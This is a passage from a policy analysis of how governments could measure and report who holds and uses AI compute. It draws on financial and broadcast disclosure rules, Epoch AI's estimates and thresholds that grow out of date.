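The chips are the same in every row. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which describes the last row but not the first. The most accurate row depends on how much influence E's 30 percent stake in D gives it. If thousands of small shareholders own the other 70 percent, E may effectively control D. If D's founder has 51 percent of the votes, E may have little influence, and the FCC's exemption would exclude E's stake.

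The FCC's method also doesn't produce shares that add up to 100 percent. B, C, D and E would all report the block, and E would report D's own chips as well. B would then have 10 percent, C and D 20 percent each, E 40 percent and the other ten companies 50 percent, for a total of 140 percent. This double counting doesn't matter for enforcing a limit. If nobody may have an interest in more than 30 percent, E is over the limit whatever the others report. But calculating an index requires first assigning each chip to one party, as Form 13F is meant to do with shares of stock.

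### Combining the two

An AI form could borrow Form 13F's separate columns for different kinds of control. One column would name whoever decides what the chips run, and another would name whoever can cut off access. In the example, D makes the day-to-day decisions, but C might be able to suspend D for breaking C's terms of service, and A might be able to seize the chips if B stopped repaying the loan. The second column would show if one cloud company could cut off five developers, which figures on each developer's share of use would not.

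The form could borrow the FCC's chart of owners, unique numbers and duty to report a transfer within 30 days. The reporting duty would suit compute well, because control of a large block usually changes through a deal that the parties' lawyers have already documented. If D sold half of its reservation to a competitor, the regulator would know within a month. The regulator would also need the power to read the contracts. Otherwise, a company could arrange a sale like Sinclair's and satisfy the form by naming a friendly owner.

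A list of who controls compute would still need a national total to show each holder's share, and no one publishes the number of accelerators in the country. A reader of Form 13F can calculate what percentage of a company a manager holds because each listed company publishes how many shares it has issued, and that number is correct even if half the managers fail to file.

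## The case against a new reporting regime for AI

A government could count the country's accelerators by requiring companies to report them. Business groups, think tanks and legal scholars have argued that such reports would take more work than officials expect, that compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and that agencies would struggle to check or use the data. Opponents can now add that private researchers already publish estimates of many of the quantities companies would report.

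### The work of filing

BIS estimated that its proposed quarterly reports would take each of 15 companies about 333 hours a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, surveyed its members and told BIS that this was too low. Answering the questions would require a company's lawyers as well as the teams that run its computers, build its models, test them, and forecast how much compute customers will want. The Chamber also found the rule too vague to follow. For example, BIS hadn't explained whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. The Chamber recommended that companies report only once a year.

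The Chamber didn't offer an estimate, but its point about the number of teams is convincing. But much of that work would come from BIS's questions about models and future plans. A company that only had to report the chips it owned, rented and used wouldn't need to involve its testers, and written instructions would settle the question about clusters for every company.

Reporting would also cost little compared with what these companies spend. Even if BIS's estimate were ten times too low, and each company spent 3,333 hours a year at $300 an hour, the cost would be about $1 million per company per year. A gigawatt of AI computing equipment, including its buildings and power systems, costs about $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers.

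Companies have some reason to distrust EIA's estimates of how much work its surveys take, too. In May 2025 three groups representing utilities asked OMB to withdraw its approval of an EIA survey about households whose power or gas had been cut off. The American Public Power Association reported that utilities that had completed the survey thought EIA had underestimated the work. In February 2026 EIA began collecting a mandatory supplement to its power plant form from state agencies, under an emergency approval that gave the public no chance to comment. It estimated that each reply would take one hour, and asked OMB for changes the next day, according to comments from the Maine Attorney General (2026) and other states.

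If EIA's data center survey took ten times as long as the agency estimates, each filer would spend 87 hours a year on it, about a quarter of what the longest Call Report takes. EIA has also taken more care this time by running pilots and inviting comments first.

Small companies have a better case against new reporting rules than large ones do. A $1 million cost that a very large company wouldn't notice could be a tenth of a start-up's budget. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford, warned that disclosure rules can favor large, established AI companies for this reason. They also noted that securities law addresses the problem by requiring less of smaller companies. BIS's thresholds were so high that no small company was likely to meet them.

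### Fairness to data centers

More recently, the industry has complained of unequal treatment. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, argues that its members cover their own power costs and should not be singled out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supports the principle of a bill about who pays for grid upgrades but objects to applying it only to data centers. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank.

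Both were talking about the cost of electricity, not about Form EIA-872, which is still open for comment. Unequal treatment is a weak argument against that form, because EIA already surveys power plants, utilities and oil companies and is also planning an annual survey of manufacturers. The argument is stronger against a return that counts accelerators, since the government doesn't ask other industries to list their computers. Supporters of such a return would have to show that holding a lot of compute gives a company a kind of power that owning other equipment doesn't.

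The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank, disputes that data centers raise electricity prices, one of the concerns that led senators to ask for the data center survey. It found that electricity in 2025 averaged 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states with the most data centers and 14.39 cents in the others, and it found no statistically significant link between data centers and faster price increases.

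But state averages can hide a sharp rise for the customers of one utility, and they can't show what prices would have been without the data centers. A better test would need figures for how much power each utility sells to data centers, which EIA is only now preparing to collect. According to Voltgrid News, EIA says no source comprehensively measures data centers' energy use.

### Compute as a measure of danger

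ITIF's Center for Data Innovation objected mainly to the BIS rule's use of compute to decide which models to ask about. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argued that a model trained with enormous compute might be harmless, while a smaller model that performed better might be dangerous. The center wanted BIS to set thresholds by performance and update them as models improved. It pointed out that the government's own AI Safety Institute had just recommended judging models by their capabilities.

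The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the reporting threshold is 10^26 operations, that training a model with some dangerous ability takes the same number, and that better methods halve the number needed every year. Three years later, a company could train an equally dangerous model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold, and would not have to report it.

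Performance thresholds have a different drawback. A company can estimate a training run's compute before the run begins, but it can't measure the model's performance until the model exists. BIS wanted six months' notice, so it couldn't have relied on a performance test.

The center's objection also matters much less if the government wants to know who holds computing power. A company with a million accelerators is important whatever it runs on them, and the existence of a small model with dangerous abilities doesn't change that company's share of computing power. The center acknowledged that data on the industry would help the government understand the country's AI capabilities and weaknesses.

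The center also feared that the paperwork would drive away contributors to open-source projects, who often work informally and in different countries. BIS's questions about who owned and protected a model's weights may have no clear answer if anyone can download them.

A duty to report large holdings of compute would avoid most of this. The companies that train the biggest open models would report their chips like other large holders, and a volunteer who adapted one of those models on a few rented chips would be far below any likely threshold. But if thousands of volunteers trained a model together on their own computers, nobody would have to file a report.

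### Whether disclosure suits AI

Guha and colleagues are more broadly skeptical. Drawing on research into other industries, they argue that disclosure works best when people can understand, act on and verify the information. Nutrition labels are poorly verified. Federal regulators stopped testing random samples of food long ago, so the labels' accuracy depends largely on the companies that print them.

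Shareholders can sue companies over false statements in their accounts, and analysts turn long filings into conclusions that ordinary investors can use. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah* argues that AI oversight should start from company reporting because it is one of the few checks on companies that has worked on a large scale. But company reporting may work because of the lawsuits and analysts, and a new AI reporting regime would have neither at first.

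The US government has already tried to list its uses of AI, and it went badly. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems, but at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to classify its facial scanning as AI. When New York City attempted something similar, officials worried that the rules would cover "every calculator and Excel document".

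Agencies couldn't agree on what to include when they described themselves, which is a bad sign for measuring deployment, since thousands of companies would probably do worse. The outlook for measuring compute is better, because accelerators are easier to define than AI and a supervisor can check owners' figures against sellers' records and electricity bills. Antitrust officials could also act on the figures when reviewing mergers. A count of chips wouldn't require the hardest disclosures that Guha and colleagues discuss, such as explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

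Their point about expertise applies to any regime, since an agency has to know what to ask and recognize when an answer looks wrong. *Position* (2024), a paper on the technical side of AI governance, also warns that badly designed disclosure rules could backfire, and proposes bringing more technical experts into government. That would help, but EIA has recently been losing staff.

Disclosure can also help companies avoid competing. Guha and colleagues cite a study of gasoline stations, which competed less after a government made them disclose their prices, because they could coordinate more easily. Cloud companies might do the same if each could see its rivals' spare capacity every quarter.

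### Estimating compute from outside

Epoch AI's work is the best evidence that a new regime may be unnecessary. The group publishes free estimates of how many AI chips companies have sold, who owns them and who uses them, along with a database of large data centers.

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales from the revenue that Nvidia reports every quarter. It divides the revenue among chip models, mostly using what executives tell investors, and then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. Epoch's *Methodology* for chip sales puts the price of the GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. If Nvidia's revenue from GB200s were $20 billion in a quarter, it would have sold between 476,000 and 606,000 of these GPUs.

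Other chips are harder to count. Google designs its own and buys them through Broadcom, so Epoch AI has to estimate both what Google spent and what each chip cost. For Amazon's chips, Epoch relies mainly on one company disclosure, evidence from large data centers and a few analysts. In most of the 90 percent ranges in its *AI Chip Sales*, the top figure is about twice the bottom.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a check when he disclosed the company's total sales outside China through October 2025.

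| Chip generation | Nvidia's figure | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell | 3 million | 2.54 million |

Epoch's total was only 2 percent too low, but Epoch undercounted the newer and faster Blackwell chips by about 15 percent, so its error in computing power would have been larger.

Epoch AI's Hopper figure also depends partly on Nvidia's own disclosure. Epoch's *Changelog* describes a bug that had made some prices too high. Fixing it pushed the estimated number of Hopper chips above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same total as before. That was reasonable, since Nvidia knows its own sales. But the agreement between the two Hopper figures is therefore not evidence that Epoch's method works when a company discloses nothing.

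For data centers, Epoch uses satellite images, local permits and company statements. The chips produce so much heat that most sites have rows of cooling machines outside. Epoch counts the machines and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and calculates how much power the computers could use:

computers' power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

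Epoch AI estimated that seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha provide 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it used the formula for the wrong type of cooling and got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts before correcting the mistake. It thinks that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts is probably between 71 and 140. It then estimates which chips the site contains, often from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

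The database started in November 2025 with 13 US sites (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*) and now has 96 sites around the world (Epoch AI, *Data Centers*). Epoch estimated on December 3, 2026, that these held 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the world total. The missing capacity probably includes many sites below 100 megawatts, which are easier to overlook.

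The 96 sites could draw 19.6 gigawatts, but data centers like these typically average 60 to 80 percent of capacity. Even if Epoch's capacity figure were exactly right, the sites' annual electricity use could also be anywhere from 103 to 137 TWh. EIA's survey would replace such estimates with metered figures, at least for US sites.

### What outsiders can't see

The broad pattern of AI chip ownership is fairly clear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that five US companies owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone had about a quarter. But Epoch assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very few chips, don't have their own entries.

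Epoch therefore makes separate estimates of use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these for the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| AI developer | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
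| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

If the other four estimates are right, Google DeepMind used between 18 and 36 percent of the five developers' total compute, which could put it well ahead of OpenAI or behind Anthropic. The concentration index for the five would change much less, from about 2,220 with DeepMind's low figure to 2,450 with its high one. Outsiders can already tell that a few developers use a great deal of compute, but they can't reliably rank them.

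DeepMind's range is wide because Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search, and doesn't publish the split. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says it is "quite unclear" how these three uses rank at the largest cloud companies. Satellite images can't show the split, because a building looks the same whoever is using the servers.

Outsiders know even less about how much compute developers use to run models for their own staff. Reported figures suggest that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the rest to run finished models, but they don't show how much of the compute for running models served OpenAI's own employees. A short return could cover only tenants and internal use, which would avoid duplicating Epoch's work and take less time to complete.

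### Relying on voluntary disclosure

Private estimates also depend heavily on existing legal duties. Nvidia must report its revenue because its shares trade publicly, and data centers need air quality permits for their backup generators. If Congress relaxed those duties, Epoch's estimates would get worse. Other private data may be unavailable to the public. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model of data centers to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

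Opponents of a mandatory regime could ask companies to disclose the rest voluntarily, which would fit the Trump administration's general approach. According to Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, the president signed an order in June 2026 that created a voluntary system for developers to share models with federal evaluators and stated that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

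Voluntary disclosure of compute has been patchy. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total power capacity over time. Of the thirteen data center operators in the 2024 study that Maksimov cites, only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's. Amazon's total could include its warehouses and grocery stores. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the company's platform in May 2026 and found that developers often didn't say which chips they had used. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, had not mentioned Huawei chips in its models' documentation, although many news reports said it trained on them.

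## The dispute over what to count and who must report

People who want AI companies to file reports disagree about what the reports should count. EIA and the European Commission count sites. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal counted computational operations, but the Center for Data Innovation wanted models to be judged by their performance instead. A regime could also count companies, chips or users. The choice largely determines who has to file, as the example of four hypothetical companies shows.

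| Company | Rule: any site of 1 megawatt or more | Rule: 10,000 or more accelerators in use | Rule: 10 million or more users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord with ten 100-megawatt buildings, whose tenants own the chips | files | – | – |
| A cloud company with 40,000 accelerators in 100 sites of 0.8 megawatts | – | files | – |
| A developer that rents 300,000 accelerators and has 200 million users | – | files | files |
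| A company with 50 million users for an assistant built on the developer's model | – | – | files |

The developer matters most to anyone worried about concentrated power, but a register of sites would omit it unless it also recorded tenants. To find out who holds compute, a government should therefore require each company to report all the chips it uses. A list of sites would still be a useful check, because a company can't easily hide a 100-megawatt building.

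Counting operations captures improvements in chips that a count of chips would miss, but it requires more rules. Many AI chips run about twice as fast when they work with numbers half as long, so a form that didn't specify the length would let a company halve its reported capacity. Asking for the number of chips of each model avoids both problems.

### How far down the size scale to go

A high reporting threshold can exempt most filers and still cover most of an industry if a few companies are much bigger than the rest. The best evidence comes from the SEC's July 2020 proposal to raise the threshold for Form 13F from $100 million to $3.5 billion. In *Reporting Threshold for Institutional Investment Managers* (2020), the SEC calculated how different thresholds would affect the 5,089 managers who had reported holdings for the end of 2018.

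| Threshold | Managers still filing | Share of reported value kept |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5,089 | 100% |
| $500 million | 1,904 | 97.6% |
| $1 billion | 1,227 | 95.7% |
| $3.5 billion | 550 | 90.8% |
| $10 billion | 278 | 84.4% |
| $100 billion | 37 | 56.7% |

The proposal would have exempted 4,539 managers, or 89 percent, from reporting. They held an average of about $510 million, while the 550 who would still have had to report held an average of about $42 billion. The SEC estimated that each exempted manager would save $15,000 to $30,000 a year.

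Roughly 100 managers held 71 percent of the assets reported on Form 13F. AI compute is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners' share of the world's total rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to about 71 percent at the end of 2025.

The SEC never adopted the change. In October 2020, Bloomberg reported that the agency was shelving it (*SEC reportedly shelving proposed change to stock reporting threshold*, InvestmentNews, 2020). Goldman Sachs analysts had counted 2,238 comment letters against the proposal and 24 in favor. Listed companies complained that they would no longer know who owned their shares and that investors could build stakes in secret. Even the two main hedge fund lobby groups doubted that their members would save as much as the SEC expected.

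The SEC may also have lacked the power to raise the threshold. The statute sets it at $100 million "or such lesser amount" as the SEC chooses. Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, argued that this wording lets the SEC lower the threshold but not raise it, according to Institutional Investor's *Why the SEC May Have Scrapped Its Controversial 13F Proposal*. The SEC had relied on a Senate committee report that said it could do both. PRIA's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025) notes that the threshold was still $100 million in September 2025. A law on AI reporting should explicitly let the agency raise or lower the threshold.

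In April 2026 the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) made a similar proposal for Form PF, a confidential report on hedge funds and other private funds. Officials use it to look for risks to the financial system. The filing threshold would rise from $150 million to $1 billion, and 43 percent fewer advisers would file. The form would still cover 94 percent of the private fund assets that SEC-registered advisers manage, compared with 96 percent now. Even with a $4 billion threshold, it would cover 87 percent.

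The agencies have not yet adopted this proposal. The comment period closed on June 23, and on August 31 the agencies were still considering the comments, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026). They also postponed an earlier set of changes to the form until July 1, 2027, so that advisers wouldn't pay to comply with requirements the agencies might soon drop. The Alternative Investment Management Association, which represents hedge funds, took that date as a sign that the agencies would finish work on the proposal by the end of June 2027, according to Chief Investment Officer's *SEC, CFTC Delay Hedge Fund Reporting Updates to 2027*.

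The Investment Adviser Association thought the SEC's proposed threshold for Form 13F was too high and suggested $500 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Critics pummel SEC effort to boost reporting threshold for money managers*. But it strongly supports the proposed $1 billion threshold for Form PF. A likely reason is that advisers and the companies they invest in use the public data from Form 13F, while they never see anyone else's Form PF. If AI reports were public, people who relied on them would probably resist a higher threshold too. An agency that kept the reports confidential would find it easier to exempt small filers later.

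### What a high threshold hides

A rule that still captures 91 percent of the value can lose more than 9 percent of the information readers want. A manager with $3 billion could own 4 percent of each of ten companies worth $7.5 billion apiece. Those holdings are a small part of the stock market, but each is a large stake in its company. The manager would no longer have had to file Form 13F, and the separate rule for stakes above 5 percent would not have covered the holdings. The SEC similarly warns that if only the very largest advisers file Form PF, they may not represent the range of what private funds do.

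In AI, the missing companies could include the next large developer. Elon Musk founded xAI, now SpaceXAI, in 2023. By September 2024, its Colossus 1 site was the world's largest AI data center, with computing power equal to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. A threshold based on the previous year's holdings would have missed a company growing that fast. The Commerce Department's proposal dealt with this by also covering companies that planned to cross a threshold within six months.

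Companies can also stay below a threshold by splitting their holdings among many small sites or, under the Commerce Department's proposal, several clusters. Form PF prevents this by counting the assets of an adviser and its related companies together toward the threshold. An AI rule should do the same for subsidiaries and sites, or a developer could avoid reporting by setting up a new company for each block of chips.

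The effect of a high reporting threshold on measured concentration depends on whether the agency knows the national total. If it does, leaving out thousands of tiny holders hardly changes the index, because their squared shares are close to zero. But if the agency calculates the total by adding up the reports it receives, the total will be too low and the index too high. A high threshold therefore works much better alongside a survey like EIA's to measure the total separately.

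Small companies have a reason besides the cost of filing to stay out of a public regime. The SEC pointed out that a small manager's report may reveal a single strategy, which competitors can copy. Similarly, a start-up that reported the chips it rents for one project would reveal more about its plans than Google would by reporting its combined holdings.

### How thresholds age

In 1975 Congress expected about 300 managers to file Form 13F. The reporting threshold stayed at $100 million while share prices rose, and by the end of 2018 about 5,000 managers were filing, though Congress had never decided to require reports from that many.

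How quickly a threshold ages depends on how quickly the quantity grows:

years to reach the threshold from one tenth of it = log 10 ÷ log (growth factor per year)

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company whose holdings grew at that rate would go from one tenth of a compute threshold to the full threshold in about 2.5 years. The computing power of the largest AI data center has grown faster, doubling every seven months, and the compute used to train leading language models has grown faster still, about fivefold a year.

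Use has grown fastest. AI models in China processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to figures from China's National Data Administration reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026).

| Quantity | Approximate growth per year | Time from one tenth of the threshold to the threshold |
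|---|---|---|
| US consumer prices, 1975–2018 | 1.03 times | 78 years |
| Value of the US stock market, 1975–2018 | 1.09 times | 28 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Computing power of the largest AI data center | 3.3 times | 1.9 years |
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times | 1.4 years |
| Tokens processed in China | 30 times | 8 months |

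President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold for training runs at 10^26 operations. A developer whose largest run was then a tenth of that size, and whose runs grew at the industry's pace, would have crossed the threshold by the spring of 2025, in less time than many agencies take to write a rule.

### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold is the easiest to understand, and companies can plan for it. It also brings in new entrants automatically as they grow, which is an advantage as long as the agency can handle the extra reports. But the number of filers can rise suddenly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of models above any fixed training compute threshold will rise at an accelerating rate through 2028.

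Lawmakers can index a threshold so that it rises automatically. US law does this with the thresholds that determine which clients an investment adviser may charge a share of profits. The SEC adjusts them for inflation every five years. This year it raised the threshold for assets under management from $1.1 million to $1.4 million, according to Honigman's *Updated “Qualified Client” Inflation Adjusted Thresholds*.

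An index of consumer prices would be nearly useless for adjusting a compute threshold, and even for money, the choice of index matters a great deal. The SEC calculated that $100 million in 1975 was equivalent in 2018 to $358 million or $453 million, depending on the measure of consumer prices. Adjusted for growth in the value of the stock market, the threshold would have been $3.57 billion, and adjusted for an investor's total returns, $9.33 billion.

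A hypothetical industry illustrates the difference. It has 10 companies with 100 units of compute each, 40 with 10 units and 150 with 1 unit. The threshold starts at 50 units, and every company's compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

| Rule | Filers at the start | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50 units | 10 | 50 | 200 |
| Raised with consumer prices, by 3% a year | 10 | 50 | 200 |
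| Raised with the industry's total compute | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The ten largest companies | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Raising the threshold with the industry's total keeps the list short, but someone has to measure the total. If the agency sets the threshold at 1 percent of last year's total and the industry has since grown 2.5 times, the threshold is only 0.4 percent of the current total. That error is tolerable. Writing the growth rate into law in advance would be worse. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, before it slowed to 2.5 times a year. A threshold that rose sixfold a year would be about 14 times too high after three years of the slower growth.

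Reviews every five years, which the SEC (2020) proposed for Form 13F, would be too infrequent for compute. Holdings that grow 2.5-fold a year would grow almost a hundredfold between reviews. Agencies may also skip reviews. The SEC last updated its definition of a small investment company in 1998, and in 2026 it proposed raising the asset limit from $50 million to $10 billion, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Proposes Increasing Small Entity Asset Thresholds for Advisers and Funds*.

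A rule covering the largest N companies never needs updating, and the agency always knows how many reports to expect. But a company can't tell whether it is the tenth or eleventh largest without knowing how much compute its rivals have, so the agency would have to work out the ranking and notify the companies each year. The share of compute covered could also fall, say from 90 percent to 70 percent over a few years, if the industry became less concentrated.

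Regulators could avoid a fixed reporting threshold by comparing each company with the largest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* applied this approach to models and estimated that about 7 a year would use at least a third as much training compute as the largest model at the time, about 15 at least a tenth, and 21 or 22 at least a thirtieth. These numbers stayed roughly stable from year to year, though the forecast's margins of error were wide. But if one developer suddenly trained a model ten times larger than any other, its rivals could all become exempt from reporting, just when a government would most want to compare the developers.

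The best arrangement probably combines a fixed threshold with an adjustable one. Every company above a low, fixed threshold would answer one question each year about how many accelerators of each model it used. The agency would use the answers to set the threshold for the full form, high enough to keep the work manageable and low enough to cover about 90 percent of the total. Reporting for private funds is already similar, in that advisers too small for Form PF would still file Form ADV, a simpler public report, and so remain in the SEC's records.

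### Choosing a measure of deployment

None of this shows a government how widely companies and agencies use AI. A good measure of deployment would have a clear definition, come from records that companies already keep, and be hard to game. None of the main candidates fully meets all three criteria.

| Measure | Clear definition? | Already in companies' records? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
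| Users | partly, since companies differ on what counts as use | yes | no |
| Text processed, in tokens | partly, since models divide text differently | yes, for billing | partly |
| Revenue | yes, once the form says which products count as AI | yes | mostly, since auditors check it |
| Agents running | no | partly, in system logs | no |
| Share of a government function | only one function at a time | partly, in agencies' case files | partly |

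A company can raise its number of AI users overnight by adding an AI summary to a search page that a billion people already visit, or lower it by deciding that reading a summary doesn't count as use.

Revenue is the most reliable of the five, because companies already have to record it accurately for their investors and the tax authorities. But it depends on prices as well as use. Xinhua reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by three-quarters in 2026, so customers would have to use the model four times as much for its revenue to stay the same. Revenue also leaves out free use and use by a developer's own staff.

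Agents are even harder to count. A coding agent may start ten copies of itself to work on different parts of a program and shut them down a minute later. The company could report one agent or eleven. Counting the hours agents run would be somewhat better, but an agent may spend most of an hour waiting for another program to finish.

China's token figures are the best evidence that a government can measure deployment. They are workable because companies already meter tokens to charge for them. China's three main phone companies now sell token plans, and Xinhua described a Beijing resident who pays about 60 yuan a month for a service that includes an AI agent and 50 million tokens. An agency could compare a provider's reported tokens with its bills, at least for paying customers.

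But the Chinese figures also show how hard token counts are to interpret. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) put daily use above 500 trillion tokens as of June, more than three and a half times the March figure. In August, Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) still reported more than 140 trillion. Use may have soared in three months, or the two counts may include different things, and the totals alone don't show which.

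Even an accurate token count mixes very different kinds of work. An investor told Xinhua that coding and agents use tokens on a completely different scale from the chatbots of two or three years ago. Tokens are also getting cheaper, and the chairman of the Chinese company DataCanvas predicted that their cost could fall to a thousandth of its current level within three years, or tenfold each year. A customer who spent the same amount every year would then buy ten times as many tokens as the year before, without necessarily getting ten times as much done.

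Chinese officials also publish measures of computing capacity and AI adoption. According to Xinhua, the industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, up 177 percent in a year, and reported that the country's computing facilities were running at 71.4 percent of capacity. (An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second.) The ministry also said that more than 30 percent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan used AI. This share is easy to understand and can't exceed 100 percent, but a factory with one AI camera counts the same as one that uses AI throughout.

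The share of a government function that AI performs would be the most useful statistic for understanding power, and a government could collect it from its own agencies. Suppose a benefits office handles 100,000 claims a month. An AI model drafts 80,000 of the decisions. Officials approve 75,000 of those drafts after a quick look, and the other 5,000 go out unchecked. AI's share of the work is 80 percent if drafting counts and 5 percent if only fully automatic decisions count. The office should report both figures and name the model's supplier, since several offices might depend on the same company. Reporting this for every government task would be impractical, but it would be feasible for a short list, such as benefits, tax audits, policing and border control.

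### A pilot to compare the measures

An agency could settle much of the argument about deployment by collecting two measures from the same companies for the same month. Tokens and the compute used to serve customers would be a good pair, because providers already meter tokens and could estimate that compute from their system logs. If responses were voluntary, the agency could use the kind of generic approval that EIA used for its data center pilots.

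The agency would then check whether the two measures gave similar market shares. In this invented result, they don't:

| Company | Tokens per month | Share of tokens | Compute used for serving | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 trillion | 67% | 200 units | 40% |
| B | 300 trillion | 33% | 300 units | 60% |

Company B uses three times as much compute per token as Company A. It may run larger models, or it may be less efficient. The agency could find out by asking both companies to report their figures separately for each model. If larger models explained most of the gap, compute would probably be the better measure of who was doing more with AI, but if inefficiency explained it, compute would overstate B's importance.

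The companies should file again six months later, after they have released new models. If the ratio of tokens to compute has stayed about the same for each company, the agency could pick whichever measure is cheaper to collect. If it has changed by a factor of five, a token count alone would be a poor guide to growth, and the permanent form would need both measures. The agency should also ask each company how many hours it spent preparing its answers, and check a sample of those answers against its bills and logs.

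A similar test would settle the threshold. The SEC could work out what a $3.5 billion threshold would lose only because it already had reports from everyone above $100 million. An AI agency that started with a high threshold could not do that calculation. It could instead ask every company with at least 1,000 accelerators for a single count, and calculate how much of the total each possible threshold would cover. If the 20 largest companies used 95 percent of the accelerators, the agency would have little reason to make the others fill in a long form, but if they used only 60 percent, it would need a much lower threshold.

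## The dispute over how often to report

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from AI companies. The Chamber of Commerce wanted annual ones. EIA has chosen an annual cycle for Form EIA-872.

Annual reports cost a company less than quarterly ones, but more than a quarter as much, because it has to set up its records and learn the rules however often it files. Annual reporting also gives the company time to check its figures against its audited accounts and electricity bills. But if the industry changes a lot within a year, officials will be making decisions with badly outdated figures.

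"Quarterly" and "annual" describe only how often companies file. The rules must also specify how long the agency takes to publish the figures, and whether the figures describe a single day or an average over the whole period. For example, Form 13F covers one day, while reports to EPA's emissions program cover a whole year.

### How quickly a figure goes out of date

Suppose a quantity grows 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the computing power of AI chips sold. The rate is only illustrative, because the total that a company or country holds may grow faster or slower. An old figure is then worth this fraction of the current level:

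figure ÷ current level = 1 ÷ 2.5^(age in years)

| How often companies file | Publication lag | On the day of release | Just before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annually | 12 months | 40% | 16% |
| Annually | 45 days | 89% | 36% |
| Quarterly | 12 months | 40% | 32% |
| Quarterly | 45 days | 89% | 71% |
| Monthly | 45 days | 89% | 83% |

Shortening the lag can do more good than filing more often. If an agency collected quarterly figures but took a year to publish them, the latest published figure would never be more than 40 percent of the current level. If it collected annual figures and published them in 45 days, the figure would be 89 percent of the current level at release and would fall below 40 percent only in the last weeks before the next release.

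Old figures do less harm to estimates of market share. If every company grew 2.5-fold a year, their shares would stay the same, and a two-year-old report would still give them correctly. Old figures become misleading when companies grow at different rates. If two companies start the year with equal compute, and one grows fourfold while the other grows 1.5-fold, the first ends the year with 73 percent of their combined compute. A report from the start of the year would show 50 percent. The latest quarterly figures, which would be between 45 and 136 days old, would show 65 to 70 percent.

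The ranking of the largest AI data centers can change within weeks. Google's Papillion site was the largest in Epoch AI's data on August 11, 2024, and Colossus 1 overtook it three weeks later. By June 2025, the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, had three times the computing power that Colossus 1 had started with. An annual list for December 31, 2024, published a year later, would have ranked Colossus 1 first and not shown New Carlisle's lead.

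### What banks do on reporting days

Some banks shrink their balance sheets for a few days around the date their figures describe, a practice called window dressing. Much of the evidence comes from repos, short-term and often overnight loans in which the borrower hands over securities and agrees to buy them back.

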